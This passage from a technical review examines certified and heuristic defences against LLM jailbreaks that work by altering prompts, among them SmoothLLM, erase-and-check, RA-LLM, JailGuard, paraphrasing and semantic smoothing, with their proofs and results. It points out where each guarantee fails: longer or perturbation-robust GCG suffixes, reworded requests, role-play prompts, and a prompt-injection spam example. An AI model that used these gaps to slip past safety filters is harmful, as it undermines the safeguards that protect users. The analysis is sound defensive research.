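Kumarappan and Mehrotra imagine an organisation that runs Llama 2, wants the defence to succeed against GCG at least 95% of the time, and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. On the fitted curve for swaps, the attack success rate first falls to 5% at $k = 5.49$, so the organisation uses $k = 6$.

The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix. At $q = 10\%$ the defender swaps 24 characters, and on average ten land in the suffix. The chance that at least six do is 0.978, which gives

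$$\alpha \geq 0.95 \times 0.978 \approx 0.929$$

Their bound ignores the small chance that a replacement matches the original character, but including it would lower $\alpha$ by only about 0.002.

The result for small $N$ depends on how ties are counted. In the formula, a tie counts as a success for the defence. Robey and colleagues mention in a note that a coin flip could also settle ties.

| Copies | DSP if ties favour the defence | DSP if a coin settles ties |
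|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 99.98% |

If a coin flip decided ties, two copies would do no better than one, so the second copy helps only because of the tie rule. That rule is also why three copies do slightly worse than two in the middle column.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra look for the smallest $N$ that reaches 95% and conclude that ten copies are "typically sufficient". Ten copies are enough, but the smallest number is two, or three if coin flips break ties. Even with $k = 8$, the value in their accompanying chart, $\alpha$ is at least 0.82 and five copies reach 95.6%.

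They also give a tighter estimate that uses the fitted curve to credit the defence for copies with fewer than six changes. This raises $\alpha$ to 0.9496, so a single altered copy, without a vote, would miss the target by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A better argument for ten copies is that $\alpha$ may be wrong. With ten copies and ties favouring the defence, $\alpha$ can fall to 0.70 before DSP drops below 95%, whereas three copies give only 78% at that $\alpha$. The extra margin is useful because there are good reasons to distrust the 0.929.

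### How far the guarantee can be trusted

The formula depends on $k$, $\varepsilon$ and the length of the suffix. The defender knows none of these for an incoming prompt, and the attacker influences all three by choosing the suffix. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images requires only the vote shares, which the defender can estimate by sampling randomly altered copies of the input.

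Small differences in those properties can change the guarantee a lot. Suppose the suffix in the worked example had 40 characters instead of 100, with the total prompt length unchanged. On average, only four of the 24 swaps would land in it. If it still took six changes to break the suffix, the bound on $\alpha$ would fall to 0.18 and the guarantee for ten copies to about 2%. A shorter suffix may well break more easily, and the real success rate could be much higher than 2%, but the certificate would not establish that.

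The estimate of $\varepsilon$ is a bigger problem. The definition concerns one suffix and many random alterations of it, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate $\varepsilon$ from a success rate averaged over attacks on 500 harmful prompts, then use it as if it held for each suffix. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix still works after 5% of alterations, or that 5% of suffixes still work after all alterations and the rest after none.

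In both cases a single copy succeeds 92.9% of the time on average. If all suffixes are alike, voting over ten copies cuts the failure rate to about 2 in 100,000. If 5% of suffixes always survive, the failure rate is 5% whether the vote uses ten copies or a thousand, because every copy of a prompt with such a suffix gives the same wrong result. The binomial formula is correct for any one suffix, but not for an average over suffixes with different success rates.

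The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suffixes differ in how strongly they push the model away from refusing, so their survival rates presumably differ too. A defender could alter each suffix many times and record its survival rate, which would show how many suffixes have an $\alpha$ below one half.

The average may also be too low, because the certificate applies to suffixes that work. The fitted curve starts at 30.5% with no characters changed, so it seems to include many attacks that failed even with the suffix intact. If 30.5% of attacks work at first and 4.4% still work after six swaps, about 14% of the working ones survive. With $\varepsilon = 0.14$, the bound on $\alpha$ falls to 0.84. Voting over three copies would then succeed 92.9% of the time, short of the target, while voting over ten would reach 99.8%.

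The curve's lowest value also limits how small $\varepsilon$ can be. For swaps on Llama 2 it is 1.3%, so no $k$ can justify an $\varepsilon$ of 1%. For patches it is 4.3%, which makes even the 5% in the example hard to reach. The patch curve doesn't fall to 5% until $k = 28$, but at $q = 10\%$ the patch is only 24 characters long, so the certificate doesn't apply.

Neither certificate covers attackers who adapt. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker can't see the random choices or adjust the suffix in response to the altered copies. Both certificates define success by the judge's verdict, so a guarantee of 99% means that the judge will find no jailbreak 99% of the time. The guarantee can therefore hold even when users receive harmful answers that the judge missed.

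Robey and colleagues claimed "provable guarantees on attack mitigation" in an earlier abstract. In the abstract of the 2025 published version, they describe the benefit as "improved robustness" and don't mention guarantees.

### What happened when they varied N and q

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on GCG suffixes for Vicuna and Llama 2, using two, four, six, eight and ten copies with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the characters altered, and ran each combination five times. Without the defence, the attack success rate was 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Altering 5% of the characters halved the rate on both models, and it generally fell further with more copies and more altered characters. With swaps and more than six copies, it dropped below 1% on both.

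Every $N$ they tested was even, so ties could occur, and the tie rule affects what a two-copy result implies about larger votes. Suppose an attack succeeds against two copies 14% of the time. If ties favour the defence, the attack succeeds only when both copies draw harmful answers, which implies that a single copy does so about 37% of the time. Eight copies would then still let through about 14% of attacks. If a coin flip settles ties, the single-copy rate is 14%, and eight copies would let through only 0.9%.

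The low success rates with more than six copies are some evidence against the worst case for $\varepsilon$. If 5% of GCG's suffixes had survived every alteration, no number of copies could have brought the success rate below 5%. Such persistent suffixes therefore seem to be rare on these two models, but we can infer little from this about suffixes found by a search that rewards persistence.

Robey and colleagues also tried suffixes found on Vicuna against five closed models. Without the defence, the suffixes worked 28.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, 24.9% on PaLM-2, 5.6% on GPT-4, 1.6% on Claude 2 and 1.3% on Claude 1. With the defence, all five rates were below 1%, though the two Claude rates had little room to fall. They tried 30 combinations of $N$ and $q$ and reported the best one for each model. A defender has to choose the settings before an attack, and so should expect somewhat worse results.

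Altering 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than altering less, because the keyword judge counts a confused but harmless reply as a jailbreak. This happened mainly with four copies or fewer, which follows from the voting formula. Suppose 20% of altered copies draw a confused reply and the rest draw a refusal. With one copy, the judge reports a jailbreak 20% of the time. With ten, at least six replies must be confused, which happens 0.6% of the time. But if $q$ were high enough to confuse the model more than half the time, adding copies would raise the measured success rate. A detector that counts refusals would then miss these attacks, even though the model's replies were harmless.

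## How does deleting parts of a prompt work, and what does its guarantee cover?

SmoothLLM's certificate depends on how a suffix responds to typos, which the defender can't check for an incoming prompt. Deletion avoids this problem because a prompt with an adversarial suffix still contains the harmful request word for word. Removing exactly the suffix leaves the plain request, however effective the suffix was. The defender doesn't know where the suffix starts, but the number of possible starting points is limited.

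### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, turned this idea into a detector called erase-and-check. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt, and flag the prompt if the filter labels it harmful.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the remainder.
3. Erase the last two tokens, then the last three, and so on up to a maximum of $d$, running the filter each time.
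4. Flag the prompt as soon as the filter labels any remainder harmful. Otherwise let the prompt through.

Suppose a six-token suffix follows a 16-token request, and $d = 10$. The first five remainders still contain pieces of the suffix. The sixth is the plain request, and the last four are the request with its ending cut off. If the filter classifies the plain request as harmful, the detector flags the prompt by the sixth erasure. A harmless prompt takes longer because the detector has to finish all $d + 1$ checks before letting it through.

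Unlike SmoothLLM, erase-and-check runs only the filter, never the protected model. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. The first was Llama 2, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful" and to choose "not harmful" when a request was unclear or incomplete. That last instruction is important because deleting parts of an ordinary prompt usually leaves incomplete sentences.

The second was DistilBERT, a small text classifier. They trained and tuned it on 400 AdvBench requests and 400 harmless prompts from ChatGPT. They also added shortened versions of the harmless prompts so that the classifier would learn to treat fragments as safe. They didn't add shortened harmful requests, because a harmful request can become harmless when its ending is removed.

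### The proof

Let $H(x)$ be 1 if the filter labels a text $x$ harmful and 0 if not, and let $E_i(x)$ be $x$ with its last $i$ tokens erased. Erase-and-check computes

$$\text{EC}(x) = \max_{0 \leq i \leq d} H(E_i(x))$$

Now take a harmful request $G$ with a suffix $S$ of at most $d$ tokens. Erasing as many tokens as the suffix contains gives back $G$, so $H(G)$ is one of the values in the maximum, and

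$$\text{EC}([G; S]) \geq H(G)$$

If the filter's answers vary from run to run, the same argument shows that the detector is at least as likely to flag the attacked prompt as the filter is to flag the plain request. Averaged over a collection of requests, the detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on the same requests with no attack.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found $S$, so it covers GCG, any better search invented later, and an attacker who has the filter's weights. The guarantee is also easy to measure, because the defender only has to run the filter on plain requests. Llama 2 recognised 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and DistilBERT recognised all of the 120 that Kumar and colleagues had held back from training. Those figures are lower bounds on the detection rate for the same requests with any suffix of up to $d$ tokens.

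Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter. Without the deletions, suffixes of 20 tokens made it label every harmful prompt safe. With $d = 20$, the certificate guarantees that such suffixes cannot hide any harmful prompt that DistilBERT recognises without one.

### Why a single alarm is enough

A majority vote over the same remainders would guarantee much less. With $d = 20$ there are 21 texts to check, counting the full prompt. If the suffix has 11 tokens, 11 of these texts still contain some of it, and in the worst case the filter labels all 11 safe, which is a majority. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a vote can't cover suffixes longer than $d/2$ tokens, and that even coverage up to that length requires the filter to recognise the request after much of its ending has been deleted.

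Erase-and-check avoids the problem by needing only one correct label. The rule does not protect harmless prompts, which an attacker could easily make look harmful. Kumar and colleagues accept this because users have little reason to get their own prompts rejected. That is reasonable when the user writes the whole prompt, but less so when it includes a web page or an email from someone else, who might want the system to refuse.

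### What the guarantee leaves out

The attacker can exceed the defender's chosen $d$ by writing a longer suffix. With $d = 20$, the guarantee doesn't cover a 21-token suffix. Erasing 20 of its tokens would probably still stop it from working, but this relies on an assumption that the suffix is fragile, not on the proof. Any text the attacker adds after the suffix also counts towards the limit.

Token boundaries create a smaller gap in the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues define the attack as tokens added to tokens, but a real system receives text and then splits it into tokens. If the request ends in "bank" and the suffix starts with "ing", the tokenizer may read "banking" as one token, and then no erasure restores the exact request. The filter would usually recognise a request with one word missing or altered, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

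Rewording the request matters more, because the proof holds only if the plain request appears intact in the prompt. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases the request until the filter labels it safe and then searches for a suffix. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the request itself as future work.

The 92% is also an average over AdvBench, whereas attackers choose their own requests. For any request that the filter always misses, the guaranteed detection rate is zero. AdvBench requests are short (8 to 33 tokens) and blunt. One example is an instruction to write a program that hacks into a secure network. The harmless prompts were questions like how solar energy works. A classifier could separate these two sets without learning much about harm.

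For two more reasons, DistilBERT's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. AdvBench contains several nearly identical requests about making bombs, so some of the 120 test requests may closely resemble training examples. Even if none do, zero misses in 120 requests is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%.

Treating every ending as removable can also cause false alarms. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that a short suffix can change what a request means. Someone might write out a dangerous request and then ask the model to refuse it and explain the danger. Erase-and-check flags this prompt too, because erasing the ending leaves only the dangerous request. Similarly, erasing the last word of a question about how to build a bomb shelter leaves a question about how to build a bomb. If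 the filter flags the shortened version, the theorem guarantees a false alarm on the full prompt, just as it guarantees detection of an attack.

Most fluent jailbreaks are outside the guarantee because they don't consist of a plain request plus a few extra tokens. Pratap and colleagues ran erase-and-check on their 100 fluent jailbreaks at three depths, the deepest erasing half of the prompt, or 198 tokens on average. The mean attack success rate was 13.16% at every depth, compared with 13.33% without the defence. Erasing from the end works poorly on role-plays because they often put the harmful question after the story, so the method removes the question early and leaves the story.

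We can't learn much more about the method from these figures, because the test doesn't seem to have followed its blocking rule. In 283 of the 1,800 runs, every shortened version counted as unsafe, which should have blocked the prompt. Yet Pratap and colleagues count 91 of those runs as jailbreaks that the defence missed. They also report that the attack success rate on one model, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 0% to 11%, which a filter that can only block prompts couldn't have caused.

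### Insertions and infusions

The same proof works for tokens added elsewhere in the prompt, provided that the detector tries every deletion that could remove them. Kumar and colleagues use "insertion" for a single block of added tokens anywhere in the prompt, which the detector handles by erasing each unbroken run of up to $d$ tokens in turn. They use "infusion" for added tokens scattered at arbitrary positions, for which the detector erases each possible set of up to $d$ tokens.

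For a prompt of $n$ tokens, including the check on the full prompt, the numbers of checks are

$$1 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{d}(n - \ell + 1) \quad\text{for insertions,}\qquad 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\binom{n}{i}\quad\text{for infusions}$$

| Mode | Where the attacker may add tokens | Checks for a 60-token prompt | Checks for a 600-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, $d = 20$ | One block at the end | 21 | 21 |
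| Insertion, $d = 20$ | One block anywhere | 1,011 | 11,811 |
| Infusion, $d = 3$ | Up to three tokens anywhere | 36,051 | 36,000,501 |

The guaranteed detection rate is the same in all three modes, 92% or 100% depending on the filter, because one of the texts left after deletion is always the plain request. The number of checks differs between modes. Covering infusions of 20 tokens in a 60-token prompt would take nearly eight quadrillion checks, and allowing two separate insertions of up to 20 tokens each would take over 300,000.

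Kumar and colleagues tested infusions of up to three tokens with Llama 2 and up to six with DistilBERT. Their harmless prompts averaged about 14 tokens. Covering six scattered tokens takes 6,476 checks for a prompt of that length and 56 million for a 60-token prompt. They knew of no attack that used infusions, and they included the mode mainly to show that the method could be extended. The suffix and insertion modes were enough for the attacks that existed.

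### Checking fewer deletions

Kumar and colleagues also propose three variants that skip most of the deletions, but none of them has the certificate. They tested the variants with DistilBERT as the filter, against GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens tuned to fool that filter.

RandEC checks the full prompt and a random sample of the remainders. With a sample of 30%, or six of the 20 remainders when $d = 20$, it detected more than 90% of the attacks. The proof doesn't account for a rate this high. When the suffix has 20 tokens, only one remainder is the plain request, and a 30% sample includes it only 30% of the time. Most of the detections must therefore have come from remainders that still contained part of the suffix. These were detected because a shortened suffix usually fails, which is the same fragility that SmoothLLM depends on. If an attacker found a suffix that worked at every length,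 RandEC could still be expected to detect about 30% of attacks.

GreedyEC tries removing each token in turn, keeps the deletion that most increases the filter's "harmful" score, and repeats. It flags the prompt if that score ever exceeds the "safe" score. After nine rounds it detected over 94% of the attacks. Nine deletions can't remove a 20-token suffix, so GreedyEC also relies on the suffix's fragility. Running more rounds wouldn't make it equivalent to the certified procedure, because it follows only one path through the possible deletions. It needs the filter's scores as well as its labels, and because it chooses deletions that raise the "harmful" score, it may flag a harmless prompt.

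GradEC replaces the choice between keeping and deleting each token with a number between 0 and 1. If $\omega$ is the list of token embeddings and $m$ the list of these numbers, it looks for

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \text{Loss}\big(H(\omega \odot m),\ \text{harmful}\big)$$

where $\omega \odot m$ means that each embedding is multiplied by its number. The filter's gradients show which numbers to lower. After each step, GradEC rounds the numbers to 0 or 1, deletes the tokens with a 0, and runs the filter on the resulting text. This needs a filter with accessible gradients, which rules out a commercial model that returns only text. It detected 76% of the attacks after 100 steps, so in this test it was worse than GreedyEC despite the more elaborate search.

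These shortcuts are a poor choice for suffixes. Full erase-and-check with $d = 20$ runs the filter 21 times and keeps its guarantee. RandEC reduces this to seven runs, while nine rounds of GreedyEC on a 60-token prompt take about 500 runs. GreedyEC saves work only when compared with the insertion and infusion modes, or when the defender doesn't know where the foreign tokens might be.

### Random deletion with the model as its own filter

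Erase-and-check needs a separate filter that recognises harmful requests. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, use the protected model's own refusals instead. Their method, RA-LLM, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt. If it refuses, reject the prompt.
2. Make 20 copies of the prompt, dropping a random 30% of the tokens from each.
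3. Generate the first ten tokens of the model's reply to each copy and look for stock openings such as "I'm sorry".
4. Reject the prompt if more than 20% of these replies are refusals. Otherwise, return the model's answer to the original prompt.

The first ten tokens of a response are usually enough to recognize a refusal because refusals begin with formulaic phrases. If a prompt passes, the model answers the original version, so the deletions don't affect the quality of the answer. But they also don't weaken an attack that passes.

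Like the strict version of SmoothLLM's vote, RA-LLM can reject attacks that a majority vote would let through. Its threshold is above zero because deleting parts of a question can confuse the model. Cao and colleagues give the example of "Do you like apples?" becoming "Do you apples?", which the model may say it can't answer.

The paper is inconsistent about whether four refusals out of 20 are enough to reject a prompt. The algorithm requires more than 20%, which means at least five, but the description of early stopping treats four as enough. For a borderline prompt, where each copy has a 20% chance of being refused, the algorithm rejects the prompt 37% of the time if it needs five refusals and 59% if it needs four.

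Cao and colleagues tested RA-LLM on 150 AdvBench requests for which GCG had found working suffixes. They used Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model built on Llama, and counted an attack as successful if the system didn't refuse:

| Attack | Model | Success without RA-LLM | Success with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix tuned to each request | Vicuna | 98.7% | 10.7% |
| Suffix tuned to each request | Guanaco | 96.0% | 6.7% |
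| Suffix tuned across requests and models | Vicuna | 83.3% | 11.3% |
| Suffix tuned across requests and models | Guanaco | 78.7% | 8.7% |

The rates without the defence are high partly because the test set includes only attacks that had already worked. Raising the threshold from 20% to 35% increased the attack success rate on Vicuna from 10.7% to 15.3%. This fairly small increase suggests that most of the attacks RA-LLM stopped had refusal rates well above the 20% threshold.

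About one in ten attacks on Vicuna still succeeded, compared with the 1% or less that Robey and colleagues report for SmoothLLM at its better settings. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the attacks and judges differed. But deletion has the disadvantage of removing words from the request as well as the suffix, and a request without its key word may no longer look harmful enough to refuse.

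### What RA-LLM's theorem covers

Cao and colleagues also prove a theorem about when RA-LLM must reject an attack. Take a harmful request of $N$ tokens and an adversarial string of $M$ tokens, inserted anywhere. RA-LLM keeps $K = (1-p)(N+M)$ of these tokens, where $p$ is the share it drops. Let $r$ be the refusal rate that the model would have on thinned copies if meaningless padding stood in place of the adversarial string, taking the position where this rate is lowest. If the threshold is $t$, RA-LLM with enough copies rejects the attack whenever

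$$r > t + c, \qquad c = 1 - \binom{N}{K}\Big/\binom{N+M}{K}$$

The fraction is the probability that all the kept tokens come from the request, so $c$ is the probability that at least one adversarial token survives. If no adversarial token survives, the thinned attack is identical to the thinned padded request, and the model refuses both equally often. If any adversarial token survives, the proof assumes the worst case, that the model never refuses the attack. The refusal rate on the attack is therefore at least $r - c$, which is above $t$.

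The proof is correct, but the condition is extremely hard to meet. A refusal rate can't exceed 1, so $t + c$ must be below 1. In other words, the chance that all the adversarial tokens disappear together must be greater than $t$. With RA-LLM's default settings, $p = 0.3$ and $t = 0.2$, this gives:

| Adversarial tokens | Chance that all disappear together | Refusal rate required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Above 90% |
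| 2 | Below 9% | Above 111% |
| 3 | Below 2.7% | Above 117% |

At the default settings, the theorem therefore covers only single-token attacks, and only if the model refuses more than 90% of the thinned copies of the padded request. GCG's usual suffix has 20 tokens. Dropping 30% of a prompt can remove all 20 only if the request has at least 47 tokens, and the longest AdvBench request has 33. Even with an extremely long request, the chance of removing all 20 would approach $0.3^{20}$, or about one in 29 billion.

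Deleting more tokens doesn't solve the problem. If RA-LLM kept only two tokens from a prompt with a 16-token request, about average for AdvBench, and a 20-token suffix, the chance that both came from the request would be 19%, still below the threshold. To reach the threshold, it would have to delete all but one token, and no model could recognise a harmful request from that.

The theorem therefore doesn't explain the fall from 98.7% to 10.7%. RA-LLM stopped those attacks because the suffixes usually failed when some of their tokens were missing, whereas the proof assumes that they always still work.

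### Why random deletion gives such short guarantees

A cleverer proof wouldn't help much. Chen and colleagues studied a closely related scheme, in which the defender masks each token independently with probability $\beta$ and averages a safety detector's scores over many masked copies. If $r$ is the average score on the original harmful request and the attacker changes $M$ tokens, the score under attack is at least

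$$r - (1 - \beta^M)$$

Here $\beta^M$ is the chance that the mask hides all the changed tokens, so the bound has the same form as RA-LLM's. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound can't be improved if the defender knows only $r$, because some possible detector has the same $r$ and performs exactly as badly under attack as the bound allows. A stronger guarantee requires further assumptions about the model.

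They still obtained an average certified radius of 6.57 tokens on AdvBench with Llama 3 as the detector and $\beta = 0.25$. The radius counts tokens changed within a padded region after the start of the prompt, so it doesn't directly measure suffix length. To reach this radius, they set the threshold at 0.000046, which flags a prompt if about one masked copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Since $0.25^7$ is just above that threshold and $0.25^8$ is below it, the method could certify at most seven tokens. It also needed a million masked copies of each prompt. In a related test with noise over the whole prompt, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero.

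Such a low threshold comes close to erase-and-check's rule of flagging a prompt if any version looks harmful. Erase-and-check has the further advantage that it always makes the right deletion, which random masking makes only by chance. This lets erase-and-check cover 20 tokens with 21 checks. *AdaptDel* (2025), which uses random deletion, reports that adapting the deletion rate to the input gives larger certified radii for text classifiers.

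### Every suffix, or only fragile ones

SmoothLLM's certificate can also give a figure above 90% for a 20-token suffix, but it assumes that the suffix breaks after a few changed characters. Chen and colleagues did not make that assumption when they applied SmoothLLM's kind of character noise to the input of a safety detector. They certified the detector against an average of 5.26 changed characters, again with the very low threshold. Robey and colleagues' GCG suffixes for Llama 2 averaged 96 characters. Nearly all of the protection in SmoothLLM's certificate against such a suffix therefore depends on the assumption that the suffix breaks easily.

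That assumption has held up well for ordinary GCG suffixes, which is why SmoothLLM, RandEC and RA-LLM all work well against them. A suffix that better withstands perturbation would void SmoothLLM's certificate. It wouldn't change erase-and-check's guarantee, because the filter's accuracy on plain requests doesn't depend on the suffix.

With erase-and-check, the attacker's best option is to find a wording that the filter misses. The defender can test for this in advance by running the filter on reworded requests. Testing only on AdvBench's own wording is a poor substitute.

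## What other ways are there to alter a prompt and read the result?

SmoothLLM and RA-LLM make random changes to the text and count refusals, while erase-and-check runs a harm filter on shortened prompts. Other methods compare the answers with one another, rewrite the prompt without changing its meaning, or add noise to the embeddings instead of the text. Some of these methods flag attacks, others only neutralise them, and several need access that only the model's operator has.

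### Measuring how far the answers disagree

JailGuard, a detector from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jailguard*, looks for disagreement between the answers to altered copies. It works like this:

1. Make $N$ altered copies of the prompt (eight by default) and collect the model's answers.
2. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging ready-made vectors for its words.
3. Compute the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair of answers, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.
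4. Divide each row of this table of similarities by its sum. The row then adds up to 1, like a probability distribution. Call it $Q_i$.
5. Compare every pair of rows, in both directions, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\ln\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

6. Flag the prompt if any $D_{ij}$ reaches a threshold, or if every answer contains a stock refusal phrase. For text on GPT-3.5, the threshold is 0.02.

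Suppose there are three copies. Two get the same harmful answer, and the third gets a refusal whose similarity to the others is 0.2. The first two rows are (1, 1, 0.2), which becomes (0.455, 0.455, 0.091) after division. The third is (0.2, 0.2, 1), which becomes (0.143, 0.143, 0.714). The divergence of the first row from the third is

$$2 \times 0.455\,\ln\frac{0.455}{0.143} + 0.091\,\ln\frac{0.091}{0.714} \approx 0.86$$

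and in the other direction it is 1.14. Both are far above 0.02, so JailGuard flags the prompt. If the three answers all had a similarity of 0.95 to one another, every divergence would be about 0.0009 or less, and the prompt would pass.

One odd answer is enough to flag the prompt. If seven answers are identical and one differs, the divergence reaches 0.02 once the odd answer's similarity to the rest falls to about 0.75. Like the strict version of SmoothLLM's vote, this rule can catch attacks that still work after most of the changes.

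When the changes break the attack in every copy, the responses don't disagree, because refusals resemble one another. JailGuard therefore has a separate rule for refusals. It has no such rule for an attack that survives in every copy, so the prompt passes if the harmful answers are similar enough.

This signal can detect attacks that don't involve a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues also wanted to catch prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in text that the model processes. In their example, a system must decide whether a message about winning a lottery is spam, and a planted instruction gets it to answer "Not spam". That answer is neither harmful nor a refusal, so a refusal count or a harm filter would miss the attack. But the answers to the altered copies differed, with a divergence of 1.12.

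Harmless prompts can also get varied answers, so JailGuard can flag them by mistake. A request for café names, for example, could produce eight quite different lists. The precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report imply that JailGuard flagged about 14% of their harmless prompts.

### Matching the changes to the attack

JailGuard has eight ways to alter text. Three replace, insert or delete random characters, and a fourth adds punctuation. A fifth swaps words for synonyms, and a sixth translates the prompt into a random language and back. The last two, targeted replacement and targeted insertion, concentrate their changes on sentences that seem important to the attack.

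JailGuard scores each sentence by counting how often each of its words occurs in the whole prompt and adding up the counts. It then alters the three highest-scoring sentences at five times the normal rate. The idea is that role-play jailbreaks keep repeating the same instructions and names. In one template, the name of an imaginary chatbot appears 19 times. But because the score is a sum, a sentence can also score highly just by being long.

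No single change worked best against every attack. Synonyms did best against the simplest planted instructions but poorly against role-play templates. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an optimisation tool to choose a mixture, in which each copy has a 52% chance of targeted insertion, 24% of added punctuation and 24% of translation. The mixture was 86.1% accurate, compared with 84.7% for targeted insertion alone. They tuned the mixture on 70% of the test data, which may explain some of the small gain.

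These settings don't suit adversarial suffixes very well. The untargeted character changes alter each character with a probability of only 0.5%. Robey and colleagues' GCG attacks on Llama 2 average 168 characters, and at that rate 43% of the copies of a prompt that long would be unchanged. None of the twelve kinds of text attack in the JailGuard data is a GCG suffix.

### Paraphrasing the prompt

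Random character changes damage the request along with the suffix. A paraphrase should keep the request readable while replacing the exact string that the suffix needs. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens, then gave only the paraphrase to the protected model. They measured these attack success rates with GCG suffixes:

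| Model | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing the prompt removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, returning both models to their ordinary behaviour. It helped little with Alpaca, an open model that answers nearly every harmful request even without a suffix. Alpaca's small improvement came from GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, so Alpaca received the refusal instead of the request.

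This method does not itself detect adversarial prompts. A defender could add detection by also running the original prompt and flagging it if the model answers the original but refuses the paraphrase. On Alpaca, this check would almost never flag a prompt.

The paraphraser also occasionally answered a harmless question instead of rewriting it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

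Paraphrasing a prompt can also turn the suffix into a readable instruction instead of discarding it. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and found that this happened in 83 of them. Some of the instructions were requests for a particular format or programming language, and others were for a cheerful tone or a role-play. Vicuna paraphrased one suffix, which contained fragments of "laughed" and "mathematics", as a request for a humorous approach using mathematical concepts. Its answer to the original prompt had offered the same approach.

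To check that these readings weren't invented, Ji and colleagues showed people one answer and two paraphrases, made from prompts with the same request but different suffixes. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some GCG suffixes seem to carry meaning. Paraphrasing still usually stops the attack, which suggests that this meaning alone is rarely enough to make it work.

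### Splitting the text into different tokens

Jain and colleagues also tried changing how a prompt is split into tokens, leaving every character in place. The usual method starts with single characters and merges common pairs step by step. They used BPE-dropout, which skips a random share of the merges, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Models should still understand ordinary text split this way because they see many broken words in training, but an adversarial suffix may depend on one particular sequence of tokens.

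Skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges reduced GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. On Falcon, another open model, the rate rose from 70% to 78%. Re-splitting tokens therefore seems to explain only part of why changing characters disrupts the attack.

Breaking up a prompt's tokens can also make a model less likely to refuse. It raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%, and Guanaco's from 31% to 33%, though Falcon's fell. Jain and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests only when the tokens look normal. The effect is small at this setting, but it is a problem for a detector that relies on the model refusing once the prompt is altered.

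### Voting over rewritten prompts

Semantic smoothing keeps SmoothLLM's vote but rewrites the prompt instead of adding typos. Ji and colleagues use seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The protected model makes the rewrites itself, so the method doesn't need a separate paraphraser. GPT-3.5 classifies each reply as an answer or a refusal.

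Which rewrite works best depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling changes much of a GCG suffix but does nothing to a fluent role-play. Summarizing might remove the fictional frame of a PAIR prompt, but in Ji and colleagues' example the summary still describes a character in a story who must commit mail fraud, and it keeps the instruction to begin by agreeing. Rewrites can also spoil harmless prompts. Putting a request to write a film review into the past tense produces "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request.

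Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrite. For each prompt it gives a probability to each of the seven, and the defence draws from these. Let $J$ be 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses, and let $C$ be 1 if an answer to a harmless prompt is correct and −1 if not. With $F$ for the model and $T$ for a rewrite drawn from the network's probabilities, training maximises

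$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacks}}\big[-J(F(T(x)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[C(F(T(x)))\big]$$

The network learned to summarise or reformat attacks and to make only light changes to ordinary prompts, so in effect it recognised attacks before the vote took place. Its training prompts came from GCG, PAIR and a collection of harmless instructions. They didn't include AutoDAN, an attack that evolves hand-written jailbreaks. On Vicuna, AutoDAN succeeded 26% of the time against the network, about the same as the 28% when every prompt was summarised. The network's main advantage over summarising every prompt is that it leaves harmless prompts closer to their original wording.

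### Masking words and filling the gaps

Self-denoising, described in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), combines random changes with a repair step. The defender masks a random share of the words in each copy of the prompt and asks the protected model to fill the gaps with fluent text that keeps the meaning. The model then answers the repaired copies, and the defender takes the most common outcome. If more than 60% of the words are masked, the defender deletes the masks instead of having the model fill them, because guessing so many words could produce a different request.

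Repairing the altered prompt matters most when the changes are heavy. Ji and colleagues tested Vicuna on GCG attacks that had worked when it was undefended, and measured how often the defended model recognised and refused them. The rate was 86% when SmoothLLM altered 5% of the characters, but 24% when it altered 30%. With 30% of the words masked, the rate was 86% if the masks stayed in place and 100% if the model filled them in.

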